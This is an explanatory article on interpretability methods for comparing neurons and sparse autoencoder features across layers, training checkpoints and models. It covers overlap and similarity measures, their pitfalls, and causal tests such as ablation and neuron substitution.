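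The average effect rose with all four measures, but it was only weakly related to correlation and most weakly to the Jaccard index. High overlap is therefore a poor guide to how strongly one latent affects another. If either of two earlier latents is enough to activate a later one, though, removing just one may have no effect. The effects are also in raw activation units, which vary greatly between latents, so differences in scale may explain some of the scatter.

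### Matching layers from their weights

Because the layers share coordinates, one can also match latents without running any text through the network. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced *SAE Match* in *Mechanistic Permutability*. The method pairs latents one-to-one by the similarity of their autoencoder weights. They tested it mainly on the 26-layer version of the language model Gemma 2.

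Scale is a complication here, because the residual stream grows longer in later layers. Each latent in these autoencoders has a threshold θ, below which it outputs zero. Balagansky and colleagues divided its encoder weights and bias by θ and multiplied its decoder vector d by θ. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged, like the rescaling of a ReLU neuron, but makes the decoder vectors reflect the growth of the stream. For the decoder, the matching then minimises

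$$\sum_i\left\|\theta_i d_i-\theta'_{\pi(i)}d'_{\pi(i)}\right\|^2,$$

where π(i) is the partner of latent i, and primes mark the next layer. They used the encoder weights as well, but the decoder alone worked about as well, while the encoder alone worked badly.

A language model then compared the labels of matched latents. It judged that almost none of the matches in the first layers had the same meaning, but the share that did rose after layer 10. When latents were followed forward from layers 10, 12 and 20, their matches gradually became less similar in meaning, but stayed substantially similar for about five layers. Chaining matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances but got worse over longer ones.

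Part of the trouble in early layers came from the autoencoders, which averaged 141 active latents per token for layer 2 and 59 for layer 3. Autoencoders with more similar averages gave better results. The same mismatch would hurt a comparison of activation sets, because in any one-to-one matching between these two layers, the shared firings of all pairs can't exceed 59/141, or 42%, of their combined firings.

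Whether later layers keep more latents depends on the measure. Balcells and colleagues found the highest turnover in later layers, but *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse for the same GPT-2 autoencoders. It counted a latent as persisting if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with that of a latent in the next layer. Only 13% of latents persisted from layer 0 to layer 1, compared with 84% from layer 1 to layer 2 and 60 to 70% at later steps.

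The percentages aren't comparable, because a cosine of 0.3 is a lenient requirement and a correlation of 0.95 is a strict one. The measures also test different things, since a layer can rewrite a feature in a new direction without changing which tokens activate it. That lowers the cosine but not the overlap, which may be why few directions persist through the first step even though firing patterns like the panic latent's do.

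In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents matched by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors are causally linked. For a latent active on a token in Gemma 2, they found the most similar latent in the previous layer, or in the parts of the same layer that write to the residual stream, and removed its contribution on that token. This silenced the later latent much more often than removing one picked at random from the five most similar candidates.

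Passed-through latents take up space in every layer's autoencoder without adding new information. *ReSAE* (2026) addresses this by training each autoencoder only on the part of the activations that a linear map can't predict from an earlier layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) instead trains one autoencoder on all layers, so each latent keeps the same number at every layer and its activations can be compared directly across layers.

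### Latents that copy a single neuron

Matching can also compare two descriptions of the same layer. A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network that takes the input to a transformer's MLP (the part of each layer that contains ordinary neurons) and predicts the MLP's output using a few active latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder latents closely copy single neurons, even though researchers introduced transcoders partly because they considered neurons too polysemantic to interpret.

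In 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, some latents copy individual neurons. A latent counted as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. Copies are a minority of the latents, but they fire so often that they typically account for around half of all latent activity in later layers. They are rare in early layers.

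Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its copy fires. They used the area under the ROC curve (*AUC*), which is the chance that the neuron is more active on a random token where the copy fires than on one where it doesn't. The median AUC was at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The 97.7% figure doesn't measure how much the activation sets overlap. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fired only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts, so their Jaccard index would be about 0.34. Raising the neuron's threshold until both fire equally often would make the comparison fairer.

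Even then, the AUC doesn't determine the overlap. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. If the neuron ranks 950 of them above all other tokens and the remaining 50 almost at random, the AUC is about 0.977 and a good threshold gives J = 0.95. But if about 23,000 other tokens rank above all 1,000, the AUC is the same and the best threshold gives J of about 0.04.

The copies were also the most reproducible latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed and looked for latents that recurred, as Paulo and Belrose had done for autoencoders. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, including 10,500 copies. The latents that recur across separately trained transcoders thus largely reflect structure already visible in the neurons.

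### Following features through training

Across checkpoints of a single training run, a neuron keeps its position, but its function may change. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked neurons whose activations correlated closely with those of a counterpart in a separately trained copy of GPT-2 small. The share of such neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of those that had a counterpart at one checkpoint still had one at the next, but they may not have kept firing on the same tokens. Correlating each neuron's activations across checkpoints would test that directly.

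Autoencoder latents don't keep their positions if researchers train a new autoencoder at each checkpoint. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues trained new autoencoders at seven points in the training of two Pythia models (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They matched latents between checkpoints by one-to-one assignment and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5 over 20,000 tokens. In Pythia-160M, 51 latents persisted through most of training, and 37 of them were present after the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps.

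Some features may seem to appear or disappear because of the autoencoders rather than the model, so a useful baseline would be the turnover between two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

Stecher and colleagues also linked latents across layers by containment. They required the two latents to fire together more than twice as often as chance predicts. This rules out trivial links to a latent that always fires, since it fires with every other latent exactly as often as chance predicts. Linked latents tended to fire in the same contexts, but one was rarely a narrower version of the other. In 99.6% of the 916 links in the network around the persistent latents, the two shared fewer than half of their eight top tokens.

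Removing all 51 persistent latents at once increased the model's prediction loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 49 non-persistent latents with a similar place in the hierarchy increased it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges overlap, although the gap was clearer in the larger model. Almost all of the effect came from 19 latents with unclear labels, many of which responded to broken characters and fragments of text. Removing the other 32 had no measurable effect, so persistence alone doesn't make a latent important to the model.

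Other methods avoid the need to match features after the autoencoders are trained. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) initialized each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder, so each latent kept the same index. Some latents still changed meaning, and their directions often kept drifting after their meanings had settled.

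Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, instead trained a *crosscoder*, an autoencoder with one list of latents for several checkpoints. Each latent has a single activation per token, computed from all the checkpoints together, and a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. Its activation set is therefore the same at every checkpoint, and overlap can't show whether the feature persisted, so they looked at how much each latent contributed to correct answers at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, a latent for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", contributed almost nothing after 1 billion tokens of training but much more after 4 billion.

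## Does firing on the same inputs mean representing the same feature?

Suppose a neuron in one network and a neuron in another have a Jaccard index near 1, and the controls in "How much overlap would arise without any shared learning?" have ruled out chance. The usual reasoning then goes like this:

1. The two neurons fire on the same inputs in the sample.
2. The best explanation is that they detect the same property.
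3. So the two networks share a feature.

Kutomanov treats the overlap of activation sets as functional similarity, which roughly assumes that neurons firing on the same inputs represent the same feature. But even an index of 1 means only that the two neurons' signatures are identical on the sample.

A large random sample supports a conclusion about the source it came from, but not about inputs from other sources. Suppose 300 inputs activate at least one of the neurons, and all 300 activate both. If the true index for that source were below 0.99, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.049.

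### Properties that occur together

Suppose neuron u detects steering wheels and neuron v detects dashboards. In a collection of photographs, 100 show a steering wheel, 100 show a dashboard and 95 show both, so the index is 95/105 = 0.90. The controls for chance wouldn't reveal that the neurons detect different features, because the two objects really do occur together in these photographs. If we add 100 photographs of detached steering wheels and 100 of dashboards with no wheel in view, the neurons still share 95 photographs, but 305 photographs activate at least one of them, so the index drops to 0.31.

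If two features always occur together in the data, no method can separate them, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* points out. Its example is someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. A single word, "sidewalktree", would be enough to describe this view but awkward for describing a tree anywhere else.

One reply is that the same limit applies to the networks. If wheels and dashboards always appeared together in training, each network may have learned the combination, and then it would be wrong to say that u detects one and v the other. This reply works if we only care about inputs like the training data, but not if we want to use the match to predict how the neurons respond to other inputs, since one may fire on a detached wheel and the other may not.

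Comparing features learned from different datasets can show how much they depend on such coincidences. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained autoencoders on five text collections, using two models that turn texts into vectors. Between 26% and 59% of the latents were shared across pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Many latents therefore aren't products of one collection's coincidences. Others had no counterpart, perhaps because the property they represent was rare in the other collection.

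### The interpretability illusion

Even if two neurons detect the same property, the inputs that activate them most can be misleading about what it is. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket or case.

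They then asked two annotators to look for patterns in sets of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed depending on where the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region each time. Second, sentences that are close in this space tend to have similar content, so ten sentences from one region often have something in common whatever the neuron detects. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

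Random directions in the layer produced patterns about as often as neurons did. In AlexNet, by contrast, randomly rotating a layer removed most of the concept detectors. The difference may be because the BERT "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, with no activation function applied to each one separately.

The illusion is a bigger problem for matching neurons by their labels than for matching them by the inputs that activate them. Two neurons that fire on the same sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels match even if nobody can say what the sentences have in common. But researchers who match neurons by labels based on the top examples from one collection can easily pair neurons that behave differently on other collections.

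Some patterns hold across sources. For about 1.6% of the neuron–word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections, which is far more pairs than chance would produce.

A diverse dataset also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, using the Pile, which combines many kinds of text. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two of these kinds, which makes consistent behaviour across the examples more meaningful. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

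Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects that research on them often relies on latents matching human concepts, even though Anthropic, whose work it examines, acknowledges that latents and human concepts are distinct.

### Same inputs, different effects

Neurons with identical activation sets can have opposite effects on the next layer. The earlier XOR network outputs 2A − B + 1, which is positive when its two inputs differ. A network for the reverse task, with a positive output when the inputs are the same, could use the same two neurons and output −2A + B − 1. Neuron A and its counterpart have an index of 1, but A raises the output of the first network, while its counterpart lowers the output of the second.

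The networks still seem to share a feature here, because both neurons detect the same property and both networks use it. The case is different if one neuron has no effect. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a feature must also affect how the model handles the concept, and activation sets can't show that.

Some components have almost no effect. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets. Removing either of two attention heads barely changed its performance, although their weights were about as large as those of heads that mattered.

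### Low scores despite shared features

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose features f₁ and f₂ occur independently, each on 10% of inputs, and have the value 1 when present and 0 otherwise. Network A has one neuron for each feature. Network B has two neurons that mix them, b₁ = f₁ + f₂ and b₂ = f₁ + 2f₂.

| Input contains | Share of inputs | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
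| Neither feature | 81% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only f₁ | 9% | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Only f₂ | 9% | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Both | 1% | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Each neuron in A fires on 10% of inputs. Both neurons in B fire on 19%, including all the inputs that activate either neuron in A. Every pair therefore has the same index,

$$J=\frac{0.10}{0.19}\approx 0.53,$$

and no pairing is better than the other. Yet B contains everything A does, because

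$$f_1=2b_1-b_2,\qquad f_2=b_2-b_1.$$

The neurons b₁ and b₂ have an index of 1 with each other, even though the difference between them separates the two features. Kutomanov's procedure would treat them as duplicates and keep only one.

Activation strengths help a little. If we count b₂ as active only above 1.5, it fires on exactly the inputs that contain f₂, and its index with A's second neuron rises to 1. But no threshold on b₁ or b₂ separates the inputs that contain f₁ from those that don't. Matching by correlation pairs f₂ with b₂ (0.89) and f₁ with b₁ (0.71), although b₁ carries both features equally.

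A sparse autoencoder could separate the mixed features. B's activations are (1, 1) when only f₁ is present and (1, 2) when only f₂ is present, so two latents with these decoder directions would each fire for a single feature and match A's neurons perfectly.

Polysemantic neurons lower the score in a similar way. Suppose a neuron responds to three features that each occur on 1% of inputs and never together. If a neuron in the other network responds to only one of them, the index for the pair is 1/3. If that second neuron also responds to two further features of its own, the index falls to 1/5. Looking at the inputs that activate both neurons can reveal the feature they share, because those inputs all contain it, such as a cat's face, while the other inputs that activate either neuron don't.

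The score also falls when one network splits a broad feature into narrow ones, as with the earlier dog neuron and its four breed neurons. *Feature absorption* is a less regular form of this splitting. *DECODE* (2026) describes it as a feature that seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead. For example, a latent might fire on every dog except dalmatians because a separate dalmatian latent fires on those. If a quarter of the dog photographs show dalmatians, the first latent's index with an ordinary dog neuron is 0.75. Adding the dalmatian latent's photographs to the first latent's brings the index back to 1.

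Whether a feature splits can depend on the autoencoder's size rather than on the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that about 70% of the latents in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had counterparts in every larger size up to 131,072. Some broad features became harder to find as the autoencoders grew, then returned at the largest sizes. A missing counterpart is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point more generally, noting that researchers may miss a feature because they chose the wrong layer, number of latents, sparsity penalty or dataset.

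### Comparing whole layers

In the example with mixed features, the two networks encode the same information in different neurons, so the next layer can use either network equally well. If the next layer applies weights w₁ and w₂ to the neurons in A, it can get the same sum from B by applying 2w₁ − w₂ to b₁ and w₂ − w₁ to b₂. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* uses this argument to justify comparing the spaces that groups of neurons span instead of individual neurons.

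The measured similarity of the two layers depends on which differences the comparison ignores. It is a perfect 1 if the comparison allows any invertible linear map, 0.80 if it allows only rotations and an overall change of scale, and 0.53 if it pairs neurons by overlap. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies of universality often disagree because their comparisons ignore different things. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second.

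The overlap also depends on how many inputs are sampled. Shi, Han and colleagues examine how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between two models. If the number of neighbours stays fixed while the number of inputs grows, the neighbours get closer and the overlap depends on finer distinctions, so it can fall even if the models are unchanged. The same should apply to a neuron's top 100 images. Two neurons may both prefer dogs to everything else but rank the best dog photographs differently. Using a fixed share of the images instead of a fixed number reduces this problem.

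There is some evidence that real autoencoders mix features differently within a shared space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but some recurred in almost none.

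The unstable latents from different runs still occupied much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide up the same region in different ways. The overlap is less surprising than it sounds, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably.

Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four was meant to make up for unstable latents firing less often.

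### Are autoencoder features the same up to a rotation?

McCann studied the residual streams of nine copies of the language model Pythia-70M, each trained from a different random start. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers it reconstructed their activations less accurately than predicting the average activation would. After McCann fitted a rotation to align two copies' activations on the same text, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance. McCann concludes that autoencoder features are universal up to a rotation, and that this rotation is indistinguishable from a random one.

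However, good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In McCann's small bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94 to 98%, while the rotated activations scored 98 to 99%. The rotation may restore most of the score just by lining up the main directions of variation.

A better test is whether each latent fires in the same places when the autoencoder runs on both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the two copies was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation clearly improved the match, but the firing was still far from identical.

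Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. In separate autoencoders trained on the copies, at least 99% of decoder vectors in the middle layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, with no rotation applied. A random rotation should leave corresponding features almost perpendicular. The agreement is also higher than the 0.80 that Song and colleagues found for autoencoders trained on a single network. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoder vectors barely changed during training. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights would test this.

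In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about this work, McCann says the rotation account would be false if rotating the activations didn't improve reconstruction between two much larger models. This test is too easy to pass, given how well noise did. Comparing which inputs the latents fire on would be a stricter test.

If each model has its own autoencoder, we can match latents by the overlap of their activation sets without fitting a rotation between the models. This works because rotating a model's activations and its autoencoder's weights together doesn't change which inputs activate each latent.

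### The case for single neurons

Measures that ignore rotation can't detect whether individual neurons recur across networks. To test whether they do, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one image classifier's activations towards a random set of axes and matched its neurons to another classifier's at each step. The average correlation between matched neurons fell steadily, which should not happen if the original axes were arbitrary. It fell in both early and late layers, and between networks with different architectures or training data.

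They attribute this to activation functions, which act on each neuron separately. The argument that the next layer can undo any linear mixing doesn't account for their effect. It shows that two layers could supply the same information, but not that training is equally likely to produce either arrangement.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a mathematical argument for individual features, though not for neurons. It assumes that each input contains only a few features from a much longer list and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, the most economical sparse description is unique except for the order of the features. Any description with a shorter list must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. Whether real networks meet the assumptions is an open question. The theorem also covers only exact descriptions, which autoencoders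 don't achieve.

Comparing whole layers is better for finding out whether two networks have the same information, while matching neurons is better for checking if an explanation of one neuron also applies to another.

### Tests that would strengthen a match

The easiest test is to repeat the comparison on inputs from another source and report each source separately, because pooling them can hide a mismatch in one source. If 9,500 inputs from the first source activate both neurons and 100 from the second each activate only one, the pooled index is 0.99, but the index for the second source is 0.

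A more efficient test uses inputs on which rival explanations make different predictions. We learn more about u and v from ten photographs of detached steering wheels than from another 10,000 of car interiors. We can also edit the dashboard out of a picture and see whether both neurons keep firing. Inputs that activate only one of the neurons are a good source of ideas about how the two might differ.

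*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this idea to labels. One language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The test includes random texts where the latent doesn't fire, plus up to 50 harder texts where a latent with a similar decoder vector fires. A vague description might pass on the random texts but fail on the harder ones. A test of a matched pair of neurons could likewise include inputs that activate the neurons most similar to each of them.

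A search for computer-generated images that activate u but not v may find strange patterns that no camera would produce. Such patterns could exist for almost any two neurons, so disagreement on realistic inputs is more informative.

None of this shows what the neurons do in their networks. In GPT-2, overlap poorly predicted how strongly one latent affected a later one. One can compare the effects of u and v by setting each to zero in its own network and checking whether the outputs change in similar ways on the same inputs. Removing other neurons that fire about as often as u and v gives a baseline. Dravid and colleagues removed thousands of shared neurons at once. This showed that the neurons matter as a group, but it didn't show that matched neurons have the same effect.

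McCann compared the effects of removing components larger than neurons, such as attention heads, from copies of the bracket model. Although the copies behaved almost identically, the effects of removing corresponding components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. These figures are imprecise because each comparison used ten components, but they suggest that models can behave similarly even when their corresponding components play different roles.

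Exchanging neurons is a stricter test. While network B processes an input, one replaces v's activation with u's activation on the same input, rescaled to v's typical size. If the neurons correspond, B's performance should hardly change. Suppose B's prediction loss is normally 2.00, rises to 2.10 when v is set to zero, and is 2.02 when u takes v's place. The share of the damage that u repairs is

$$\frac{2.10-2.02}{2.10-2.00}=80\%.$$

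The comparison with zero is necessary because a neuron that does nothing can be replaced by anything without harm. For the same reason, the test isn't very informative if removing v has little effect, which can happen when other neurons do the same job.

An exchange can expose a false match, as the mixed features show. Suppose a third network has a neuron equal to f₁ + f₂. This neuron has an index of 1 with both neurons in B. Replacing b₁ with it changes nothing, but replacing b₂ with it makes B's two activations proportional to each other, so the next layer can no longer separate f₁ from f₂.

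Gerasimov and colleagues mention a 2026 benchmark that judges matches between autoencoder latents by both removal and substitution. Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, allow a similar test. McCann found that vectors made for one copy of Pythia disrupted the other copies when applied without a rotation. McCann predicts that the vectors will transfer better after rotation. Testing this would show whether the rotation preserves the directions' effects in addition to the autoencoder's reconstruction quality.
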